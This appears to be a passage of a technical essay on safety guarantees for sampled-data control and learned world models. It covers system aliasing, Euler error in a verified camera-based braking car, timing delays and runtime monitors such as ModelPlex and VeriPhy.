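Even an exact map can belong to more than one plant, as with Schaa and Berger's two spiraling plants. Suppose a point moves around a circle of radius 1 metre, and a sensor reads both of its coordinates once per second. At 1 radian per second, the point turns 57 degrees between readings. At 1 + 2π ≈ 7.28 radians per second it turns 417 degrees, which is a full circle plus the same 57 degrees. In both cases the matrix A has the form

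```
A = [ 0  −ω ]
    [ ω   0 ]
```

where ω is the turning rate, and exp(A) is a rotation by ω radians. The two exponentials are equal, so from the same start the two points give the same readings forever. A million readings at this rate separate them no better than two.

*System Aliasing in Dynamic Network Reconstruction* (Yue, Thunberg and colleagues, 2016) calls this system aliasing. It differs from pathological sampling, in which the readings miss part of the state, because here the sensor measures the whole state at every sample.

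Varying a held command doesn't necessarily help distinguish the two plants. Because A is invertible here, B_d = A⁻¹(A_d − I)B. If the command acts 7.28 times as strongly on the fast plant as on the slow one, both plants have the same A_d and B_d. A designer then can't use the readings to tell the plants apart without already knowing the true strength of the actuator.

The ambiguity undermines the bounds on motion between samples, because those bounds need a limit on the plant's speed or acceleration, and the readings fit both the slow point and the fast one. The slow point accelerates at M = 1 metre per second squared, so the curvature bound MT²/8 allows a loss of 12.5 centimetres between samples. The fast point accelerates at M = 53 metres per second squared, so the same bound allows 6.6 metres, more than the width of the circle.

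Further knowledge of the plant can settle which turning rate is correct. The readings fit every rate of the form 1 + 2πk, where k is a whole number. The slowest alternatives to 1 are 7.28 radians per second forward and 5.28 backward, so if the point can't move faster than 5 metres per second, only the rate of 1 remains. More generally, Yue and colleagues show that the map determines A if every eigenvalue of A has an imaginary part smaller in size than π/T. A is then the principal logarithm of A_d, divided by T. The readings can't confirm such a limit, so it has to come from knowledge of the plant.

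Knowing part of the equation can also be enough. *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification* (2016) considers how a partly known or sparse A can simplify the task. Sparsity does not help with the rotating points, because both matrices have zeros in the same places. But suppose the two measured quantities are the position and velocity of a mass on a spring that oscillates at 1 radian per second. The alternative at 7.28 radians per second would then require the position to change at 7.28 times the measured velocity, so the designer can reject it.

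Sampling at a second period can also distinguish the slow point from the fast one. Half a second after a reading, the slow point has turned 29 degrees and the fast one 209, so they are on opposite sides of the circle. Yue and colleagues test a model by fitting it at one period, using it to predict readings at another, and checking whether the errors average zero. Their lemma allows any second period that is not a whole multiple of the first, but this condition is too weak, because rates of 1 and 1 + 4π radians per second give the same readings every half second as well as every second.

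A less simple ratio between the two sampling periods leaves less ambiguity. With periods of 1 and 0.7 seconds, two rotations give the same maps only if their rates differ by a multiple of 62.8 radians per second. A single sensor that reads every 0.1 seconds has the same limit, because 0.1 seconds is the longest interval that divides both periods evenly. Schaa and Berger's irrational ratio removes the ambiguity, but only with perfect data.

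The most direct remedy is to sense faster, and the commands don't have to change any faster. Recovering the rate of 7.28 from the sensor readings requires a sensing period below 0.43 seconds. Noise remains a problem even then. Yue and colleagues show that two almost identical sampled matrices can have logarithms that imply very different connections between the variables. They therefore recommend fitting A directly to the readings instead of fitting A_d and taking its logarithm.

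### Maps that no differential equation produces

The map x → −x/2 is stable, and each step halves the state and reverses its sign. But no scalar differential equation dx/dt = f(x) with unique solutions can produce it, whatever the sampling period.

To see why, we can compare a solution that starts at 1 with one that starts at 2. The map sends them to −0.5 and −1, so the solution that started higher ends lower. Both are continuous, so they must be equal at some time in between. From then on they follow the same equation from the same state, so they stay equal and can't end at different values.

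A plant with a second state variable can produce these readings. Suppose a point (x, y) spirals inward, turning half a circle and halving its distance from the center in each period. Its x coordinate follows the map exactly at the sample times, but between them it also depends on y, which the map omits. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, x never exceeds 1. If y starts at −10, x reaches about 7 halfway to the next sample, although the readings are still 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. The scalar map therefore can't bound x between samples.

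A controlled plant can also follow this map from sample to sample. If dx/dt = u and the controller holds u = −1.5x_k/T, the state moves in a straight line from x_k to −x_k/2. Solutions from different initial states can cross here because their commands differ. The argument therefore applies to the plant's map with the command fixed. For a scalar plant, the next state must increase with the present state at each value of the command.

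Similar tests exist for plants with more variables. For a linear plant, each eigenvalue of A_d has the form exp(λT), where λ is an eigenvalue of A, so it can't be zero. It is negative only if λ is complex, and complex eigenvalues of A come in pairs, so A_d must have an even number of negative eigenvalues. For a nonlinear plant with unique solutions, no two states can lead to the same next state under the same command. A neural network can easily map two states to the same next state. That may be accurate if the plant has impacts or hard stops, but then a smooth differential equation is the wrong description.

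These impossible maps can come from ordinary mistakes. An Euler step of 1 second for dx/dt = −1.5x gives exactly x → −x/2, while the true factor is 0.22. Measurement noise can also produce them. If dx/dt = −5x and T is 1 second, the true factor is 0.0067, so a fitting error of 0.02 can make the fitted factor negative. The fitted map still predicts the samples well, but it has no continuous path between them to check. Yue and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the sampled matrix has no negative real eigenvalues.

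### World models trained at one frame rate

Most world models are transition maps with a fixed time step. Laird and Clark (2026), in *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models*, find this structure in Dreamer agents, which train inside a learned model, in models that predict abstract features of future images, and in video generators such as GameNGen, which simulates a game frame by frame.

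Training a world model on more video at the same frame rate doesn't help distinguish between plants that behave identically at the sampled times. Fixed-step training also doesn't ensure that the learned map is one a differential equation could produce. The model's internal state often has no physical units, which makes it hard to apply a known speed limit or the fact that velocity is the derivative of position.

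The risk of confusing two rotation speeds depends on the frame rate. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) gives 2.5 milliseconds as an example of a fixed training step. Two different speeds that look the same when sampled at that step differ by at least 400 turns per second, a difference few machines could produce. At ten frames per second, the minimum difference is only 10 turns per second, which a wheel or propeller can easily produce.

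*Time-Aware World Model* addresses the fixed step by giving the network the step length as an input and training it on many lengths. The network can then predict the state after any interval in a single step. The varied lengths also provide the extra sampling periods that distinguish plants whose samples match at one period. But this input doesn't guarantee that predictions over different intervals are consistent. With a constant command, predicting 0.3 seconds ahead and then another 0.7 seconds should give the same state as predicting 1 second ahead in one step. An engineer can use any difference between the two results as a test of the network.

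*RAR* (2026) applies variable steps to interactive video models. It labels each frame with a position proportional to physical time instead of its number in the sequence, so equal time intervals have the same spacing at every frame rate. The user can change the step during a prediction, using short steps for detail and long ones to cover more time with the same memory, but a long step still skips whatever happens within it.

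Laird and Clark learn a differential equation instead. Their network has an internal position q and momentum m, and a learned energy function H(q, m) determines how they change:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂m, dm/dt = −∂H/∂q − γ ∂H/∂m + G(u).

The constant γ represents damping, and G converts the command u into a force. A numerical method called leapfrog moves the state forward in time, and a second network turns q into an image. The training data are 50,000 simulated videos of a damped mass on a spring, with 0.4 time units between frames, and the tests use steps from 0.05 to 1.5. The mass takes about 3.14 time units to complete a swing.

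At shorter steps than in training, the predicted images match the true ones closely. At longer steps, the original model's learned force adds too much energy, which Laird and Clark prevent by limiting the size of G. The motion then stays bounded but still drifts out of time with the real spring. Dividing each step into four almost entirely removes this drift, even at a step of 1.5, where each substep is 0.375, close to the training step. Since the learned equation is the same throughout, they attribute the drift to the numerical method.

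They concentrate on long steps because a model that has only learned a smooth curve could also predict accurately at short steps. But the short steps are the relevant test for safety between samples, and the true images at those steps provide the faster sensing that the training data lacked.

A learned equation can also compensate for errors in the numerical method. For an undamped spring at 2 radians per second, a model that matches every frame exactly with one leapfrog step of 0.4 must learn a rate of about 1.95, because leapfrog at that step makes the simulated spring oscillate slightly too fast. If an engineer then uses very short steps to simulate the motion between frames, the model falls behind the real spring by about 3 degrees per time unit. Leapfrog also limits which plants the model can learn. At a step of 0.4 it is stable only for springs slower than 5 radians per second, so the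 model will fit the frames with a slow spring even if a faster one produced them.

None of this proves a bound on the motion between samples. Laird and Clark measure only the difference between images, averaged over whole predictions, and acknowledge that this is an imperfect measure of error in the physical motion. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that learned world models in general lack error bounds that hold before anyone acts on a prediction. He contrasts them with older simplified models of physical systems, including one with such a bound that helped control the cooling of a research data center. But engineers had to calibrate the constants in those older models for each site, and the guarantees covered only seconds.

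For a learned differential equation, Grönwall's inequality could bound the model's error between samples, but only if the error in the learned rate of change is bounded throughout the region. Accuracy at the samples doesn't guarantee this. For example, the two rotating points agree at every reading, but their velocities at the same place differ by 6.28 metres per second.

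## What must a verified discrete-time world model add?

In the braking problem of Akinwande and colleagues, the camera is the only learned part of the environment. The car's motion follows an equation with known constants, so a short calculation shows how much the verified discrete steps differ from continuous braking and what a guarantee for a physical car would still need.

### The verified braking car

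The state is the distance d to a stationary obstacle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the speed v, from 0 to 30 metres per second. Twenty times per second, one neural network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels. Another uses this estimate and the true speed to choose a braking command u between 0 and 1. The car's deceleration is a = 2.53 + 5.40u, so it slows at 2.53 metres per second squared without braking and at 7.93 under full braking. With T = 0.05 seconds, the model's Euler step is

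d_{k+1} = d_k − T v_k

v_{k+1} = v_k − T a_k.

Akinwande and colleagues trained their world model on simulated images. The model's only inputs are the car's state and the height of the sun, and the verifier allows a different sun height at every step.

Each of the 10,000 cells of starting states spans 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The procedure first simulates 5,000 random starts in a cell and rejects the whole cell if any of them leads to a collision, even if some of its states are safe. For the remaining cells, it computes bounds on every image, command and next state. These bounds loosen with each step, so a later stage works backward from the collision to show that the states reached partway cannot lead to it. With color images, the procedure verified 4,677 cells, 4,216 of them in this later stage. With an older image generator for grayscale images, it verified 6,536 cells and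 rejected the other 3,464, whereas an earlier method left 3,868 undecided.

For every start in a verified cell and every sequence of sun heights, the theorem guarantees that the modeled car stops within 238 steps and that d is positive at every step until then. The guarantee of stopping adds little, because a car at 30 metres per second slows to zero in 238 steps even without braking. The procedure rejects 35 per cent of cells, but most of these would fail with any controller, because even immediate full braking can't prevent a collision from about 32 per cent of the grid.

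### What the Euler step leaves out

If the deceleration is constant during a period, the exact next distance is

d_{k+1} = d_k − T v_k + aT²/2.

The Euler step omits the last term, so it understates the distance left by at most 7.93 × 0.05²/2 = 0.0099 metres, but it computes the speed exactly. Akinwande and colleagues do not report this error, but it follows from their constants.

The errors add up over a stop. Each step's error is T/2 times the speed lost in that step, so the total is T/2 times the starting speed, however the car brakes. From 30 metres per second, the total is 0.75 metres, which is more than the width of a cell.

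This error looks cautious if the two cars brake identically. Under full braking from 30 metres per second, the exact car needs 56.7 metres to stop and the modeled car needs 57.5, so if both start 57 metres from the obstacle, only the modeled car hits it. But after the first step the exact car is slightly farther from the obstacle, so its camera produces a different image and its controller may choose a different command.

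The caution can fail, for example, with a hypothetical controller that doesn't brake until its distance reading is 57.202 metres or less, and then brakes fully. Both cars start 58.7 metres from the obstacle at 30 metres per second.

| | Euler model | Exact motion |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after 0.05 s (m) | 57.200 | 57.203 |
| Command | Full braking | None for another 0.05 s |
| Outcome | Stops 18 cm short | Hits the obstacle at 1.1 m/s |

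The 3-millimetre difference delays the exact car's braking by one period. This adds about a metre to its stopping distance, which is more than the safety margin the Euler model adds over the whole stop.

The procedure would reject the cell that contains this start, because a modeled car that starts half a centimetre farther away also brakes one period later and crashes. Checking neighboring starts therefore gives some protection, but it doesn't prove the exact car safe, because the two cars can end up more than a cell's width apart.

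### Repairing the step

The formalism of Akinwande and colleagues can already represent this error. At every step, the verifier can add any value from a disturbance set to each rate of change, but in both of their case studies this set contains only zero. The exact step is an Euler step with aT/2 added to the rate of change of distance. This term is between 0.063 and 0.198 metres per second while the car is moving. If the set for that rate contains every value from 0 to 0.199, the verifier's range of next distances always includes the exact one, even in the last step, when the car stops partway through. The verifier would then run the image model and the controller from every distance in this range, so the proof would also cover the commands that the exact car receives.

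This repair is simple but loose. The verifier would let the error vary independently at every step, so the range of distances could widen by 2.4 metres over 238 steps, although the true total is at most about 0.75 metres.

Using the exact map avoids this. The extra term is T²/2 times the deceleration, so the next distance is still linear in the speed and the command, and the existing tools can handle it. In the last step, however, the exact formula would make the car roll backward after stopping, so the computed distance could miss up to a centimetre of its approach. Counting any distance of 1 centimetre or less as a collision corrects for this. Either repair requires a new verification run, which could change the number of verified cells.

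The Euler error is not conservative for every requirement. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a model that renders exactly one image for each state. Its braking car moves in Euler steps of 0.1 seconds and must stop within 3.5 metres of a stopped vehicle without hitting it. At the highest starting speed, 6.4 metres per second, a real car with the same braking would stop about 0.32 metres farther from the vehicle than the modeled one. If the modeled car stopped at 3.4 metres, it would pass the test, but the real car would stop at about 3.7 metres and fail. Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop with the rendered images. They leave the transfer to the real system for future work and suggest a statistical bound on the difference between the two loops.

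### Covering the path between checks

Unlike the braking car, the taxiing aircraft needs a margin for the time between steps. Akinwande and colleagues use the aircraft to compare image models but do not run their verification procedure on it. In their model, the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centerline. Its sideways position p follows dp/dt = 5 sin θ, where θ is its heading error.

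The aircraft's sideways speed can't exceed 5 metres per second. By the rate bound, if two consecutive samples are equally far from the centreline, the aircraft can stray at most 5 × 0.05/2 = 0.125 metres farther out between them. If a verifier shows that |p| ≤ 9.875 at every step, the aircraft therefore stays on the runway between steps too. A proof that the heading error stays within 10 degrees would reduce this margin to 0.022 metres. The margin excludes some starting positions, because the benchmark's starting set extends to the runway's edge.

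The model takes 20 steps for every steering command, since the controller updates the steering angle only once per second. A check made only at those updates would need a margin of 2.5 metres, a quarter of the distance from the centerline to the edge.

The 0.125-metre margin covers the path between correct samples, but a guarantee also has to allow for errors in the samples themselves. The Euler step keeps the heading fixed for 0.05 seconds while the aircraft turns. At a steering angle of 12 degrees, this misplaces the aircraft by up to 1.3 millimetres per step and about 2.7 centimetres over one steering command.

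### From verified steps to a physical guarantee

Suppose the verifier computes a set N(x_k) of possible next states for each state x_k, and proves that h ≥ m at every step of every sequence in which each next state x_{k+1} belongs to N(x_k). If the plant's real next state always belongs to N(x_k), the real samples form one of these sequences, so h ≥ m at every sample. If h can't fall more than m below its sampled values between samples, then h ≥ 0 at all times.

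Each assumption in this argument is a claim about the physical system that the verifier can't establish from the model alone. The table lists these assumptions.

| Premise | Possible evidence | Status for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement covers all times | A continuous-time specification, with a proof or margin that links it to the steps | The specification covers steps only, but the car comes closest at the end of a step |
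| The hold has a bounded period, delay and jitter | Worst-case computing times, tests of the actuator and a timer that detects late updates | Exactly 0.05 seconds, with no delay |
| The next-state set contains the real next state | An exact map or proved error bound, measured limits on the plant, and a bound on the effect of camera errors | Euler step, zero disturbance and no formal link to the camera |
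| A physical limit bounds the motion between samples | Known limits on speed or force | The speed never increases |
| The model includes disturbances and contacts within the interval | Limits on wind, slope and grip, and a model of impacts | None included |
| A safe command remains after all the margins | A new verification run with the margins, or a proved backup maneuver | Shown for verified cells without margins |

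The next-state set has to cover rounding error and uncertainty about the brakes as well as discretization error. Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and don't claim that the bounds hold despite rounding errors in the bounding software. Uncertainty about the brakes may matter much more. If full braking slowed a car at 7.43 metres per second squared instead of 7.93, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would need another 3.8 metres to stop, which is five times the Euler model's total error.

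For the camera, the important quantity is the command that a real image produces. The perception network used with color images has an average distance error of 0.384 metres on simulated test images. In Geng and colleagues' braking system, replacing a camera image with a rendered one changes the braking command by 0.025 on average, which changes the deceleration by about 0.25 metres per second squared with the strongest brakes they consider. These figures are averages, but a proof needs a limit that covers the worst case or, for a statistical guarantee, holds with a stated probability.

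Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalizes. For example, an engineer can measure a car's tire grip and compare it with the value in an equation, but it is harder to tell whether a new street scene resembles the training images closely enough.

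The limit on motion between samples must also come from outside the sampled data, because two plants can produce the same samples while moving differently in between. The taxi speed provides this limit for the aircraft, and for a machine it might come from the motor's maximum force and the smallest mass the motor moves.

Disturbances can change within an interval. If a tire loses grip for the first half of a period, the car travels farther than if it loses the same grip in the second half, although its speed at the next sample is the same. The next-state set must therefore cover the disturbance's effects on distance and speed together. When a moving part hits a hard stop, its velocity changes almost instantly, so an acceleration bound that was valid before the impact no longer applies. A speed bound may still apply, but it gives a larger margin. If the part hits the stop and bounces back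 between two samples, the model also needs a rule for the impact, as in a hybrid program.

Each allowance reduces the available distance. A car at 30 metres per second and 60 metres from the obstacle has 3.3 metres to spare under ideal full braking. With the weaker brakes it would need 60.6 metres, so no controller could stop it in time from that start. The designer would have to exclude that starting state, lower the speed limit or improve the brakes. Liu and colleagues note that with several requirements, the tightened conditions may also conflict and leave no permitted command.

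### Late samples and delayed commands

The braking model assumes that the camera takes its image, the networks compute a command and the brakes respond at the same instant. In a real car, each of these takes time. If the car needs to switch from no braking to full braking at 30 metres per second and the command arrives one period late, the stopping distance grows by 1.02 metres. The Euler step overestimates the stopping distance by only 0.75 metres, which isn't enough to cover the delay.

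Jitter is variation in the length of the sampling period. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (2026) considers controllers that share a computer with other tasks, which can interrupt them so they miss their nominal period. The sampler, the controller and the hold still act together, but at irregular intervals. The designer chooses a bound on the jitter, and the method produces a linear controller that keeps the system stable for every sequence of intervals within that bound. A larger bound protects against more irregular timing but can reduce performance when the timing is normal.

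That guarantee is for stability, not safety. A safety verifier could treat the length of each step as another uncertain input. For example, if a step can last from 0.045 to 0.06 seconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels between about 1.35 and 1.8 metres before the next command. The verifier has to cover this whole range, because an average rate of 20 updates per second doesn't limit how long the longest step can be.

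The longest gap also matters when the safety proof comes from a continuous-time controller. *Reach-Avoid Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility via Input Constrained Backstepping* (2026) proves that such a controller still reaches its target safely when it holds each command constant between updates, provided the sampling period is below a threshold. If a late update makes the gap longer than that threshold, the theorem no longer applies.

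Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, show how a safety filter can handle a known delay. If a command takes effect n periods after the controller computes it, the previous n commands will change the plant's state first. The controller stores these commands and uses the plant's equation to simulate their effect, starting from the latest measurement. The filter applies its safety condition at the predicted state, where the new command will take effect. The controller then adds the new command to the stored list and removes the oldest.

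If the braking car has a delay of one period, a controller that measures 58.7 metres at 30 metres per second would choose its command for the distance one period later, about 57.2 metres. The controller can't affect the motion before then, so the method also requires the plant to stay safe until the first command arrives.

Singletary and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the prediction is accurate, or if its error stays within a known set that the filter allows for. During the delay, the system runs on commands already sent, without feedback. A longer delay therefore gives modeling errors more time to grow, even when the delay is known exactly.

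They simulate a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled robot, that must stay within half a metre of a fixed point. The ordinary filter keeps it there at 40 updates per second but fails at 20, and also fails with a delay of 30 milliseconds. The robust filter, which allows for estimation errors and motion during the hold, keeps the robot within the limit. It checks its condition for every state the robot could reach in one period under any permitted command. This is conservative, and near the boundary of the safe set there may be no command that meets the condition. In that case, the filter switches to a backup controller that can bring the robot to a smaller safe region.

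*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses delays that the filter's model doesn't include. If the delay is known, a verifier can include it in the world model by adding the commands that haven't taken effect yet to the state. For a delay of one period, the state becomes distance, speed and one waiting command. At each step, the car moves under the waiting command, and the controller's new command replaces it. If the first waiting command is known, the grid of starting states needs no extra cells, but the verifier still has to track the uncertainty in one more variable.

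### Checking the premises while the system runs

A plant that met every premise during testing can stop meeting them later, for instance when its brakes wear or its computer becomes overloaded. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive run-time checks from a verified hybrid program. A theorem prover turns the program into arithmetic conditions on measured values and proves that any measurements meeting those conditions are consistent with the program. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents this as the step that transfers a safety proof from the model to the physical system.

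Their example is a water tank whose contents x must never exceed a limit m. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds and sets the net inflow f, which can be between −1 and 1 litre per second. The verified program only allows f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so that the contents can't exceed the limit before the controller runs again. If the tank has room for 1 more litre and ε is 2 seconds, the inflow can be at most 0.5 litres per second.

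ModelPlex produces three monitors for a system like this:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. If the command breaks the rule, a verified fallback replaces it.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements. If t is the time between them, the contents must have changed by ft, and t must not exceed ε.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the command would stay safe for the whole period if the plant deviated from the model by a bounded amount. If the real inflow could exceed the commanded one by 0.1 litres per second, the limit on f would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

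The model monitor checks only the samples. Suppose a tank with a 10-litre limit holds 9 litres and the inflow is 0.5 litres per second. A surge raises the contents to 11 litres after one second, and they fall back to 10 by the next measurement. The monitor accepts this reading because it matches the model's prediction, even though the tank exceeded its limit between measurements. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that, without a bound on how far the real motion can depart from the model, the monitors detect deviations at the sampling points but not between them.

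The prediction monitor covers the time between samples by assuming such a bound. It doesn't test the bound there, so evidence for it has to come from the plant's physical limits or from a faster sensor.

Exact monitors would also raise many false alarms, because real measurements never match an equation perfectly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include expected errors in the model before they derive the monitors. Suppose the measured contents x_s can be wrong by e, the real inflow can be up to g times the commanded one, and the controller's clock can run slow by a fraction c. The real time between two runs can then be as long as ε/(1 − c), and the command must satisfy

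f ≤ (1 − c)(m − x_s − e)/(gε).

With 1 litre of measured room, ε = 2, e = 0.1, g = 1.1 and c = 0.05, the limit on the inflow falls from 0.5 to 0.39 litres per second. The formula combines assumptions about the sensor, the valve and the clock into one condition that a computer can check at every update.

For the braking car, a similar check could make a proof about images unnecessary. The time-triggered braking rule uses only distance, speed and the limits of the brakes. At 30 metres per second, a car that may go one more period without braking needs 57.8 metres to stop. A supervisor that brakes fully at any shorter distance would therefore prevent the collision whatever the networks command. The supervisor would need a reliable distance measurement from another sensor, such as radar, and allowances for sensor error, delay and weak brakes. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable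 Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the whole state.

If the car's measured state, allowing for measurement error, lies entirely within verified cells, the proof applies again from that moment. But the supervisor could not simply check whether the car is in a verified cell, because a car that starts in one may later pass through a rejected cell. This can happen because the procedure rejects a cell if any state in it leads to a collision.

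*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) carries this approach through to machine code and tests it on a small robot that drives toward obstacles at up to 25 centimetres per second. The robot's control cycle takes 180 to 220 milliseconds. With ε set to 220 milliseconds, the robot may keep driving only if it is at least 5.5 centimetres from the obstacle, the distance it could cover in that time. The software represents each number as an interval that contains the true value, so rounding can't make an unsafe command look safe. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near an obstacle, the monitor rejected its command and the fallback stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres away.

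The monitor for the robot's surroundings also checks timing, and it fails if a cycle takes longer than ε. To keep cycle times predictable, the program clears unused memory after every cycle instead of waiting until memory runs low. If this monitor fails, the program stops its control loop and reports a violation. The user's own software can then try to stop the robot, but the proof no longer guarantees that this will prevent a collision, because its physical assumptions have failed.
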